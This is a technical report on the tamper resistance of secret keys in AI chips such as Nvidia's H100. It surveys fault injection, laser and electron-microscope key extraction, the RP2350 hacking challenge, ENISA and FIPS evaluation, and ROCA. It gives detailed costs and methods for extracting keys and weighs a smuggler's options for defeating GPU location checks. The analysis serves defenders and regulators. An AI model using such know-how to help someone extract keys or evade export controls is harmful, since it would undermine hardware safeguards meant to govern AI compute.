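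Repeated checks force the attacker to cause several faults in one start-up. Suppose each fault works 1% of the time, independently of the others, and each attempt takes three seconds, as on the AMD processors. The average times to succeed are then as follows:

| Faults needed in one start-up | Chance per attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 hours |
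| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 9½ years |

Someone with 100 GPUs could attack them all at once and would get the first key about 100 times sooner. Even so, a few extra checks would make a large difference if the attacker had to defeat each one. The Xbox One's boot ROM had 13 checkpoints where the program confirmed that it had executed the earlier steps in order. Gaasedelen's second fault diverted the processor into his own code, so the remaining checks never ran. Designers therefore have to prevent such diversions as well as duplicate the checks. As Bittner's team notes, no model covers every possible fault, so designers cannot prove that they have found all the diversions.

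Programmers can add checks of this kind with little drawback beyond somewhat slower code. Bittner and colleagues found most of the checks they recommend in the leaked code for an updated version of the Tegra X1, but not in the Tegra X2.

Another approach is to limit what a successful fault exposes. Buhren and colleagues propose that the boot ROM mix a hash of the firmware into the secret, instead of a version number that the firmware supplies. An attacker who ran their own firmware would then get a secret that matched only that firmware, and no verifier would accept it. Nvidia's attestation keys already depend on measurements of the firmware, but its identity keys are permanent. The method also works only if the boot ROM mixes in the hash before an attacker takes control. Gaasedelen took over the Xbox One's security processor before it had derived its keys, so the method would not have protected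 them.

### Why a boot ROM cannot be patched

A manufacturer builds a boot ROM's contents into the silicon, so an update can't change them. An update can replace the firmware that runs next, but by then a fault in the boot ROM has already given the attacker control. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Gaasedelen calls his attack "unpatchable" for this reason.

Some chips allow small corrections to their boot ROM. The Tegra X2, for example, can apply patches from spare fuses, which Nvidia provided for fixing critical bugs. But the fuses hold little data, and the code may have no bug to fix. The instructions in AMD's comparison were correct, but the processor failed to carry them out. A patch could add more checks, but it could not make the processor tolerate a voltage drop.

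The owner would also have to install any patch. A console owner might install one to keep playing online, and a cloud company might do it to reassure its customers. But someone who wants the key can disconnect a GPU from the network and leave it unpatched until they have extracted it.

Blocking the software route to a fault attack may not prevent the attack. Researchers first caused faults in Intel's processors by using a software setting to change the supply voltage, and extracted keys from SGX enclaves. After Intel blocked access to the setting, another team attached wires to the voltage regulator and caused the same kinds of fault on patched machines. Moving the regulator inside the processor would prevent that connection, but an attacker could still cause faults with a coil.

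The manufacturer can correct the design in the next version of the chip, but this won't protect chips it has already sold. Exporters have already shipped large numbers of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

### Twelve years against a GPU's working life

An AI chip has to keep its key secret only until newer chips overtake it and it costs more to run than it is worth. If a manufacturer sells a model for two years and buyers use it for five, the key has to stay secret for seven years from the launch. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted five years longer than that, in a product that cost a few hundred dollars. A GPU costs many times as much, so its manufacturer could afford at least the same protection.

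The other two chips would have failed.

| Chip | Launch | Public attack | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | More than 12 years |
| Tegra X2 | January 2016 | 2021 | About 5 years |
| Epyc, Zen 3 generation | March 2021 | August 2021 | 5 months |

The researchers broke AMD's Zen 3 processors so quickly because the same method worked on three generations, and they only had to find the new timing. A manufacturer that reuses its security processor from one GPU to the next takes the same risk, since an attack that took years to develop for the old model could work on the new one within weeks of its launch.

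The twelve years also overstate how much work the Xbox One required. If the CyberSec Guru's account is right, Gaasedelen needed about two years, working alone and with no previous experience of fault injection. Others may have tried and failed before him, but nobody knows how hard they tried. By 2026 the console was obsolete, and Gaasedelen was interested in repairing and preserving old machines. By contrast, the owner of a restricted GPU has the strongest reason to attack it in its first years, when it is worth the most, and can pay a team to start the day it goes on sale.

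Publication dates show only when an attack became public. A researcher gains a reputation by announcing a break, but a smuggler or an intelligence service would lose the advantage, because the verifier would stop trusting the chip. If either of them started at launch and took as long as Gaasedelen did, they would have the key for the last five of the seven years.

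## What can a laboratory read once the chip is opened?

The attacks described so far left the chip's package closed. Manufacturers often need to look inside the package to learn why chips fail, and laboratories around the world do this work, called failure analysis. Instruments that can find a broken wire can usually find a blown fuse too, and some instruments can tell whether a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1. Researchers have used this equipment to read data from every kind of storage in which a chip might keep a key. They did this on smart cards, microcontrollers, memory chips and FPGAs, but not on data-centre GPUs.

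### Needles, beams and lasers

A microprobe is a very fine needle that an operator places on a wire inside a running chip to record the data passing along it. Most wires in a modern chip are too thin and too deep to probe directly, so the operator first digs down to the wire and builds a metal contact on top of it with a focused ion beam (FIB). This is a stream of gallium ions that can cut through material or deposit metal with a precision of around 10 nanometres (nm). The operator can also use it to cut one wire and join two others.

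A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and forms an image from the electrons that come off it. It can show details as small as a few nanometres. Electric charge on a structure changes how bright it looks in the image, so an SEM can show stored charge as well as shapes.

Infrared lasers can reach a chip's transistors through the back of the silicon. The transistors lie in a thin layer at the front, under many layers of metal wiring that block the view from that side, but silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres (µm). In *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) call such methods semi-invasive, because they expose the silicon but leave it intact, and the chip usually still works.

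The equipment is expensive to buy but not to rent. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues, 2020) gives a price of $500,000 to $1 million for a professional laser microscope. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018) puts the rent at $300 an hour, including an operator. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* gives a price of about $70,000 for the microscope used in a 2010 attack. That was probably a second-hand price, since a new focused ion beam workstation usually costs several times as much. Someone who rents a machine with an operator doesn't need to know how to run it, but still needs to know where on the chip to look and what the images mean.

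### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip

Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer security specialist, used the $70,000 microscope in an attack he presented at Black Hat, a security conference, in February 2010. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010) identifies his target as Infineon's SLE 66PE family. Computer makers used SLE 66PE chips as TPMs, and the family is older than the SLE78 that Roche attacked.

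*Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) reports that Tarnovsky dissolved the chip's package in acid and used rust remover to help take off layers of protective wiring. He then placed a needle on the connection between the chip's core and its memory, where the data was unencrypted. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software. In his slides, Tarnovsky (2010) combines the needles with fault injection, which can make a processor output the contents of its memory.

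The work took Tarnovsky six months. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and that independent tests had found it would require great skill. Joerg Borchert, one of its vice-presidents, added that "you are just attacking one computer". That defence is fair if each chip holds a unique key, but Tarnovsky spent most of the six months working out the method, which he said would work on every Infineon chip with the same design.

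Needles would be much harder to use on an H100. Its wires are far thinner than those of a 2010 security chip, and they face the circuit board, so an attacker would have to detach the chip or dig through the silicon to reach them. The other tools suit a large modern chip better.

### Reading a chip that is switched off

Read-only memory (ROM) is the easiest storage to read, because its contents are part of the chip's wiring or transistors. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues explain in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) that an attacker can strip the chip down to the right layer, photograph it and use software to turn the photos into data. Video game enthusiasts routinely do this to preserve old games, mostly with chips from older manufacturing processes. ROM is therefore not a safe place for a secret that many chips share, such as the 63 keys in the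 Tegra X2's boot ROM.

Blown and intact fuses look different under a scanning electron microscope (SEM). *Nano-Enigma*, a 2024 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, described an attack on a chip that kept the encryption key for its flash memory in fuses. According to InfoconDB, the speakers removed the chip's layers with common household items and then read the key with an SEM. Nvidia also keeps its GPUs' keys in fuses, though the GPUs are made with a much more advanced process.

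Zonenberg and colleagues used a focused ion beam to read antifuse bits in the RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller. Vendors had claimed for years that antifuses were much harder to read than other memory, but after this result Zonenberg and colleagues called the claim "untrue." *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) had described antifuses as a promising place to store keys, partly because manufacturers can build them on processes as advanced as 7 nm.

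A laboratory can read a chip that no longer works. Skorobogatov and Vertal examined an airbag control module from a 2021 Mercedes-Benz van after an accident. An electrical surge had burned holes in the packages of its processor and memory chip, melting wires and vaporising some of the silicon. The memory chip held 16 KB of data in EEPROM, a rewritable memory that stores data as electric charge and keeps it without power. The researchers practised on blank chips of the same type and wrote known data into two of them to learn where each bit was. They then imaged the damaged chip's cells with a scanning electron microscope and recovered all the data without error.

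Skorobogatov and Vertal call their approach affordable, but its price is unknown and they keep their preparation methods secret. The general technique, however, is public. Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods (2016) had already shown in *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* that an SEM could read such memories from the back with largely automatic imaging.

An attacker reading a GPU's fuses would have less help. Nvidia sets the fuses that hold the identity key before it sells the GPU, so the attacker cannot write test patterns to find out which fuse holds which bit. The attacker would also have to find the fuses on a chip with 80 billion transistors. An SEM can help with this kind of search. *Finding the AES Bits in the Haystack*, by Kison, Frinken and Paar, describes using one to locate the encryption circuit in a small microcontroller.

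A manufacturer can make the fuses less useful to an attacker by encrypting the key they store. Xilinx, which makes FPGAs, offers this option for its Ultrascale chips. But the chip needs a second key to decrypt the first, and Xilinx built the same second key into the metal of every Ultrascale chip, so an attacker would need to extract it only once.

### How a laser reads a memory cell

An ordinary memory cell contains two pairs of transistors. In each pair, one transistor conducts and the other blocks, and the two pairs hold each other in that state. Which transistors conduct determines whether the cell stores a 0 or a 1. Almost no current flows through the cell at rest.

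In thermal laser stimulation, an infrared laser warms one transistor at a time, and the temperature difference creates a small voltage. If the warm transistor is conducting, that voltage reaches a transistor in the other pair and slightly opens it, so the memory cell draws a few nanoamperes more. If the warm transistor is blocking, the current doesn't change. A computer maps the current as the laser moves across the chip. The bright spots are in different corners of the cell for a 0 and a 1.

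Lohrke and colleagues used this method on a 20 nm Xilinx Kintex UltraScale FPGA that kept a 256-bit AES key in battery-backed memory. The back of the chip was already exposed, so they did not need to open the package or thin the silicon. They took about 7 hours to find the memory and locate each bit. After that, a scan took 72 seconds and the whole extraction less than 15 minutes. They tested seven keys, and their software read all seven without error. They estimated that, at rental prices, the attack would cost $2,100 to develop and $75 for each key.

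Xilinx had protected the chip against power analysis with a counter that could erase the key after too many restarts. The counter did nothing here, because the FPGA was off except for the battery power that preserved the key. The laser images also showed the counter's setting, in the row of memory above the key.

Two years later, Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues extracted a key from the same type of FPGA with equipment that cost less than $110,000 to buy. They added a suitable laser and amplifier to a machine sold for fault-injection tests. Their scan took about 7 minutes instead of 1.2, because a motor had to move the whole microscope.

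### Finding a key without knowing the layout

In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues tried to automate the search for the key. They wrote hundreds of random keys into a chip, took a laser image for each one and trained neural networks to predict the bits from the images. The networks learned where each bit was and what it looked like, without information about the chip's design.

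A different method, laser logic state imaging, was used on two of the three chips. The attacker makes the chip's supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a fixed frequency. Light reflected from a conducting transistor varies at the same frequency, while light from a blocking transistor hardly does. The attacker can therefore see the state of each transistor directly, without measuring a tiny change in the chip's current. The equipment for both methods costs around $1 million.

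| Target | Process | Key size in the test | Imaging time | Cost at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed memory of the Xilinx FPGA | 20 nm | 256 bits | 1.7 hours | $509 |
| Main memory of a Texas Instruments microcontroller, otherwise blank | 180 nm | 512 bits | 22 hours | $6,500 |
| The same memory, otherwise full of random data | 180 nm | 512 bits | 173 hours | $52,000 |
| Registers of an Intel FPGA | 60 nm | 16 bits | 2.2 hours | $667 |

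The lowest prices are somewhat optimistic. The Xilinx figure is based on 50 images, but the researchers used at least 100 to locate all 256 bits, which would double the cost. They tested their networks on new images of the same chip used for training, not on a second chip with an unknown key. They expected other chips of the same model to differ very little.

A bigger obstacle for a GPU is that this automated approach needs a chip into which the attacker can write many different keys. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot extract a key from memory that nobody can rewrite, such as fuses. An attacker would need conventional reverse engineering to find a GPU's identity key. The method may still work on keys that the chip decrypts or receives later, because those pass through registers that can hold many different values.

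Masking gave limited protection. In a preliminary test on images of the Xilinx memory, the researchers treated pairs of stored bits as the two halves of a masked bit. The networks learned to find both halves and combine them. On the microcontroller, this worked for only some pairs.

Lohrke and colleagues expect that a laser could also read the start-up values of ordinary memory cells, which some PUFs use as their secret. The chip normally erases these values soon after deriving the key, so an attacker would have to stop it before then. Other researchers had stopped the clock of an Infineon SLE 66PE by lowering its supply voltage, while its memory kept its contents. They obtained a laser response from the memory but extracted no data. Some PUFs leave a permanent physical record of their secret. One type creates the secret by breaking down the oxide in one of two identical transistors, and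 researchers using an SEM could tell which one had broken down in more than 99.9% of cases.

### Are the transistors in an AI chip too small to read?

Light cannot show arbitrarily small details. The smallest distance *d* that a microscope can resolve is roughly

*d* = λ / (2NA),

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. Lohrke's lens had an NA of 0.71, so at a wavelength of 1.3 µm it could resolve about 920 nm. An immersion lens, made of solid silicon and pressed against the chip, can reach an NA of about 3, which gives 1,300 / 6, or about 220 nm. Shorter wavelengths would show finer details, but silicon absorbs them unless the attacker grinds it extremely thin.

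A laser can read a memory cell by heating it only if it warms one transistor much more than its neighbours. Lohrke and colleagues therefore expect the method to need a cell about twice as wide as the laser spot, which makes the cell roughly 470 nm wide with the best immersion lens they considered. TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5 nm process, and it has reported that the smallest memory cell on the 5 nm process has an area of 0.021 µm².

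| Structure | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Key memory cell in the Xilinx FPGA, 20 nm process | 2,800 × 3,100 nm |
| Ordinary memory cell, 20 nm process | 300 × 300 nm |
| Smallest cell that Lohrke and colleagues expect to read | 470 nm wide |
| Smallest memory cell on TSMC's 5 nm process | Same area as a square 145 nm wide |

A laser spot 220 nm across would cover nearly two of TSMC's smallest cells at once. Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues think processing the images could double the resolution, but the cells would still have to be about 235 nm wide. The 2021 paper suggests, without testing it, that neural networks could separate the overlapping signals of smaller cells. Chips this advanced also use FinFETs, transistors with a different shape, and these teams had not measured how that affects the method. On the published evidence, the ordinary memory cells in an H100 are too small to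 read this way.

But the key may not be in the smallest cells. Xilinx's key memory cells were about ten times the minimum width the process allowed, probably because its designers wanted them to be reliable and use little battery power. If designers kept the same ratio on TSMC's 5 nm process, the cells would be about 1,450 nm wide and a laser could distinguish them easily. Ordinary memory cells have also shrunk less than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. Their width fell by about half between the 20 nm and 5 nm processes.

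A fuse and its transistor also usually take up several times the area of an ordinary memory cell, because the transistor must be wide enough to carry the current that blows the fuse. Lohrke and colleagues expect a laser to have little effect on the fuse itself, and do not know whether the circuits around it would reveal the key. An SEM can resolve structures much smaller than a fuse on any current process.

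While the chip uses the key, it may also hold a copy in registers, which contain more transistors than memory cells and are usually larger. A scan can take minutes, and the attacker would have to keep the key in the registers throughout, for example by stopping the clock. Some encryption circuits make this easier by leaving the key in their registers until the power goes off. A designer can easily prevent that by having the circuit overwrite the key immediately after use.

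The cheaper laser equipment would probably not be enough for this. It worked on the Xilinx FPGA because only the key memory drew current from the battery, so a change of a few nanoamperes stood out. A GPU's registers share their power supply with billions of other transistors, whose combined leakage is many millions of times greater. The attacker would probably need the more expensive method that measures reflected light.

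Tee and Happel write that an adversary could potentially extract a GPU's key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. They cite the 2021 paper for the laser method, but that paper supports no stronger claim, because its most advanced target was a 20 nm chip with unusually large cells.

### Shields on the front and coatings on the back

Manufacturers of security chips often cover the front with a mesh of fine wires. The chip checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, and can stop running or erase its memory if it finds one. According to Tarnovsky's slides, an attacker will probably need a focused ion beam to get past the mesh. A laser or scanning electron microscope used from the back of the chip doesn't touch the mesh.

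The back is harder to protect. An attacker can polish away a simple opaque coating, so researchers have tested coatings whose presence the chip checks using light sources and sensors in the silicon. The check needs a lot of power and doesn't work while the chip is off. In 2021, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues knew of no such coating ready for mass production.

The attacker's laser is also hard to detect with sensors. A silicon light sensor will probably miss the laser used for thermal stimulation, because the photons carry too little energy to trigger it. A temperature sensor would have to detect less than 50 milliwatts of heat on a chip that may itself produce hundreds of watts.

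Lohrke and colleagues had more success adding noise with a circuit that drew a small, random current from the FPGA's battery line. When the current's fluctuations reached 400 nanoamperes, they could no longer make out the memory in the laser image, even with more laser power and five averaged scans. They estimated that the battery would still last 11 years, but did not count the power used to generate the noise.

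Fuses have no such protection. An attacker can disconnect the GPU completely, wait as long as they like, and then take apart a chip that cannot react.

### The cold plate and the stacked memory

An H100's package makes a laser attack easier in one respect, because removing the cooler exposes the back of the GPU chip. The chip lies face down beneath a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate. Its memory chips are stacked beside it on a shared slab of silicon, so they do not cover it.

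Once the chip is opened, it has no cooling, and the lens has to go where the cooler was. A GPU at full load would overheat almost at once. But the attacker needs only the small security processor, so the rest of the chip can stay idle, and a chip with a stopped clock produces much less heat. An immersion lens is a bigger problem than heat, because it has to touch the silicon and usually needs the silicon to be thinned and polished. Grinding down a chip of about 8 square centimetres while it is still attached to its memory could easily crack it.

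The same package makes an attack from the front very difficult. Tens of thousands of tiny solder connections join the GPU to the silicon underneath, and an attacker would have to separate them to reach the wiring. The GPU would almost certainly never run again, but that might not matter to an attacker who only wanted to read the fuses.

Newer designs may block the laser without any special coating. Some processors stack one chip on top of another, which hides the back of the lower one. Intel's 18A process puts the wires that supply power on the back of the silicon, between the laser and the transistors. Neither is a security feature, and an attacker might cut through with a focused ion beam (FIB), but this would be slower and riskier than shining a laser through unobstructed silicon.

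### Whether the GPU survives

IOActive (2025), the security company where Zonenberg works, says that preparing a chip for its antifuse attack carries a small chance of damaging it, and that a real attacker would probably buy several. Buying several works when the chips share a secret, but not when the attacker needs the unique key from a particular GPU. An owner with thousands of GPUs, however, may not care which GPUs the keys come from.

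A smuggler needs the GPU to work after the key is extracted. An owner who takes a GPU apart to read its fuses can give the key to a decoy, but no longer has a working GPU to move to China. Reading the fuses with a scanning electron microscope is therefore nearly useless for defeating a location check, even if it always recovers the key. It could still be worthwhile if the key let the owner sign false reports about other hardware.

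A smuggler needs a method that leaves the GPU intact, such as a laser, but can accept some failures. If an attempt ruins the GPU with probability *p*, the smuggler loses on average *p*/(1 − *p*) GPUs for each one that survives with its key copied. At a failure rate of 20%, the loss is a quarter of a GPU per success, or $7,500 if each GPU costs $30,000. That is 100 times the $75 that Lohrke and colleagues estimated for reading a key.

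## How do evaluators measure tamper resistance?

Banks and passport offices, like a regulator of AI chips, put chips with secret keys in the hands of people who may want to copy the keys. Suppliers of bank and passport chips usually pay an independent laboratory to attack each new chip before it goes on sale. The laboratory looks for the easiest attack that works and scores how difficult it is. Under Common Criteria, the scheme that certified the Infineon chips in which Roche found his flaw, "secure" means only that a chip resists attackers of a stated strength (TU Graz lecture, 2024).

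### Points for the cheapest attack

European laboratories take their points from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a document from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's web page for the document gives 16 December 2025 as the date of the final text of version 2.

An evaluator scores two phases of each attack. The first is developing the attack and demonstrating it on one chip. The second is repeating it on another chip using written instructions from whoever developed it. The sum of the two scores is the attack potential.

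| Factor | Points for development | Points for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 5 (over a month), or 6 in exceptional cases | 0 to 8, or 10 in exceptional cases |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 2 (proficient), 5 (expert), 7 (experts in several fields) | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 5 |
| Number of chips needed | 0 (under 10) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 |
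| Equipment | 1 (up to €10,000), 3 (up to €200,000), 5 (above that), 7 (several kinds above that) | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test chips | 0 (none needed) to 9 (closely guarded) | Not allowed |

Manufacturers lend laboratories special test chips with known keys or weaker protection to speed up the work. The evaluator also estimates how hard the attack would be without these chips, and the lower of the two difficulty totals normally counts. Real attackers can sometimes buy a substitute, as Roche did with his Feitian card.

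A chip gets no rating if its lowest-scoring known attack scores 15 points or less. From 16 points it counts as resisting attackers with "basic" potential, from 21 "enhanced-basic", from 25 "moderate" and from 31 "high". The scheme's top level of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5, requires resistance to high attack potential, and AVA_VAN.4 requires resistance to moderate potential. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764* (2026) matches the levels the same way in its summary of a draft European standard.

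ENISA expects the tests for AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months for a new chip. If an attack would take longer, the evaluator extrapolates from partial results. The developer can dispute the evaluator's score, and if the two cannot agree, the certification body decides. Roche's project lasted two years with breaks, so a laboratory on this schedule could easily have stopped before finding what he found. However, the laboratory would have had design documents that he lacked.

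### A public test of a one-dollar chip

Laboratories keep the details of their attacks confidential, so outsiders rarely see how they arrived at a score. The RP2350 microcontroller is a partial exception, because its maker invited the public to attack it. Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, launched the chip in August 2024 and sells it for about a dollar. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's antifuse memory within a month. When nobody succeeded, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It had received four valid entries by then, and paid the full $20,000 for each.

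The chip had most of the defences designers recommend against fault attacks. It ran only signed programs, and its debugging connection, which engineers can use to inspect a chip's memory, was permanently off. It also had glitch detectors and a small coprocessor that added random delays and checked that the program ran its steps in order.

Aedan Cullen cut power to the antifuse memory while the chip was reading its settings. The designers had expected something like this, so they made the chip also read a known test word to confirm that the memory was working. But without power, the memory kept returning the test word, and the chip accepted it as its settings. Those settings happened to turn debugging back on.

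Marius Muench briefly lowered the supply voltage so that the processor skipped an instruction while handling a reboot command. The processor then ran his unsigned program. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the glitch detectors did not stop him because they were calibrated for a faster clock than the one the chip uses at that stage.

Kévin Courdesses ground away part of a chip's package and fired a laser pulse at the back of the silicon. The fault made the chip check the signature of a genuine program and then run a different one. He had built the laser system himself, and he published its manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), under the name courk. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such home-made systems at less than €1,000.

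The fourth winner, a team from IOActive, read the antifuses with a focused ion beam. At that point the team could tell only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits was a 1.

Raspberry Pi had also hired a security company, Hextree, to test the chip. Hextree got past the memory locks with two electromagnetic pulses during one start-up, without triggering the detectors. It also found that even at their most sensitive setting, the detectors missed enough voltage drops to make voltage attacks feasible.

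Muench's attack is the easiest to score because he called it "a multi-month project" and needed only a voltage glitch. Raspberry Pi publishes the chip's documentation and boot code. The time needed to repeat the attack and the number of chips are assumptions.

| Factor | Development | Repetition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | Over a month, then less than a day |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert devises it, a proficient user follows the instructions |
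| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | Public |
| Number of chips | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 10 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | ENISA classes electrical glitching equipment as standard |
| Special test chips | 0 | – | None |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 18 |

With 18 points, the RP2350 would be rated as resistant to attackers with basic potential, but AVA_VAN.5 requires 31. If the attack took less than an hour to repeat, the total would be 15 and the chip would get no rating.

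### What the maker changed

Raspberry Pi released a corrected version, A4, in July 2025. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, A4 replaced the boot ROM and changed the circuits around the antifuse memory, which stopped the four fault attacks. The company withdrew its unsold stock of the original but had already sold more than half a million boards. It did not fix the antifuses themselves. Instead, it recommended storing each secret bit as a pair, either 01 or 10, because IOActive's method could not tell the two pairs apart.

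Raspberry Pi also admitted that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults reliably, and the cost of laser attacks.

The corrected chip lasted about 14 months. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, recovered a secret from an A4 whose glitch detectors were set to maximum sensitivity. Its paper, *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), explains that transistors give off faint light when they switch. The researchers used this light to find the register that can override the ban on debugging, then changed two of its bits with a laser. They needed about $250,000 of equipment and had to open the chip's package.

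If this attack took as long as Muench's and used as few chips, but needed an expert each time, it would score between 24 and 28, depending on how an evaluator classed the equipment. That is still below 31, but one redesign seems to have moved the chip up by one or two ratings. Raspberry Pi completed the redesign in less than a year and had to change only some layers of the chip's wiring.

### Smartcard scores and AI chips

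ENISA designed its point system for smartcards, and parts of it suit AI chips poorly. Adding the scores for developing and repeating an attack can hide how easy it is to repeat. For example, an attack scores 31 for development alone if it requires more than a month (5 points), experts in several fields (7), documents that only a few individuals may see (9), more than 100 chips (3) and several kinds of very expensive equipment (7). If it yields a master key that every chip shares, repeating it takes no further work and adds no points, but the chip still gets the top rating. A regulator worried about a smuggler attacking hundreds of GPUs should therefore ask for the two scores separately.

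Evaluators may also dismiss an attack as "not practical" if it takes too long to be useful. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss, which makes a week-long attack useless. This doesn't protect a GPU from an attack by its owner, who will not report it lost. For keys shared across a whole system, ENISA suggests a limit on attack time of three to five years, after which card issuers normally replace a generation of cards. Some GPU keys would have to last longer, for seven years.

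The points for chips, by contrast, probably make a smartcard score too low for any attack that destroys many GPUs, even though ENISA tells evaluators to consider the cost of samples. An attacker who ruins 100 smartcards loses very little, but 100 GPUs at $30,000 each cost $3 million, and the development column adds at most 3 points for them.

A score can also go out of date without any change to the chip. ENISA puts high-end laser workstations in the class of equipment costing between €10,000 and €200,000. If a home-made laser costing €1,000 can carry out the same attack, the attack's score falls by 4 points, enough to move a chip that scored 34 from high to moderate resistance.

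### ROCA

In 2017, seven years before EUCLEAK, Matúš Nemec and colleagues found a worse flaw, now known as ROCA, in Infineon's certified products. An Infineon software library generated weak RSA keys, so an attacker could work out a private key from the public key alone, without touching the card.

To generate the two secret primes of an RSA key quickly, Infineon's library looked only at numbers of the form

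*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, and *k* and *a* are random. A small version shows the problem. If *M* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210. The powers of 65537 give only 12 of them. Three quarters of all primes are therefore impossible, and the proportion rises steeply as *M* grows. For 2,048-bit keys, *M* was almost as long as the prime itself, so the attacker had far fewer possibilities to consider and could use a known mathematical method to search them.

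Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $80 in rented computing, and that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw. It blocked their certificates in November 2017 and gave cardholders new elliptic-curve keys.

Some of the affected products had both Common Criteria and FIPS certificates, and the flaw had existed since at least 2012. The researchers found it without a laboratory, by generating large numbers of keys on cards they could buy and looking for patterns.

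ROCA and EUCLEAK were both mistakes by an experienced manufacturer in software that evaluators had examined. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a chip has no undiscovered flaws, but better evidence that known attacks are difficult, because laboratories try them. Four entrants broke the RP2350, which no such laboratory had certified, in under five months, whereas Roche took two years to break a certified chip. The comparison is rough because a prize drew many people to the RP2350 challenge, but it suggests that certification keeps out many attackers.

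### The physical levels of FIPS 140-3

American government agencies rely mainly on FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic products from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists features that a product must have, and an approved laboratory checks that they are there. The physical requirements vary with the type of product, but in outline they are as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
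|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and visible traces after interference |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; if a cover opens, the product erases its secrets |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, immediate erasure, and protection against induced faults |

A product gets a separate level in each area that applies to it, and the lowest becomes its overall level, so its physical security level can be higher than its overall level. For example, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of NIST's list of products under test, lists Apple's key-storage hardware as "SL2/PH3", which apparently means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

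FIPS levels do not measure how much an attack would cost. A hard coating that delays a failure analysis laboratory by an afternoon could meet the same requirement as one that delays it by a month. A FIPS certificate also does not necessarily mean that anyone measured the chip's power use, because NIST did not define a pass mark for side-channel tests when it introduced FIPS 140-3.

### Testing for leaks without finding the key

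The international standard ISO/IEC 17825 describes how to do such a test. The tester records two groups of traces, for example one in which the chip encrypts the same message every time and one in which it encrypts random messages. If the chip leaks nothing, the average power use should be the same in both groups. At each moment in the traces, the tester calculates

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

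where *m* is the average of a group, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of traces in it. A *t* above about 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Noise alone would produce such a value at roughly 1 moment in 150,000.

The smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured had averages 5 units apart and a standard deviation of about 10. With 2,000 traces in each group, *t* is about 16 and the card clearly fails, but with only 100 in each group, *t* would be about 3.5 and the card would pass. A pass means only that the tester saw no leak with that number of traces and that equipment. The basic test also compares only averages, so it can miss a chip with faulty masking, where the secret affects only the spread of the measurements.

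The test can also give false alarms. A trace with 100,000 moments has about an even chance of exceeding 4.5 somewhere by luck, so testers repeat the measurement and check whether the same moment exceeds that threshold again.

A real leak may also be useless to an attacker. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000, this time for a side-channel attack on the AES software that decrypts the RP2350's firmware. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), the company's own team could tell a key of all 0s from a key of all 1s, but could not use the difference to narrow down an unknown key by much. After almost six months without a winner, the company switched off one of the software's two main defences to make the challenge easier, and later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. One reader commented that the prize was too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

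### Open designs

Evaluators of a closed chip see documents that nobody else can check. But anyone can read the circuit designs and firmware of OpenTitan, a root of trust that Google and the British non-profit lowRISC began in 2019. Caliptra is a similar open design meant to be built into larger data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022, too late to be included in Hopper GPUs.

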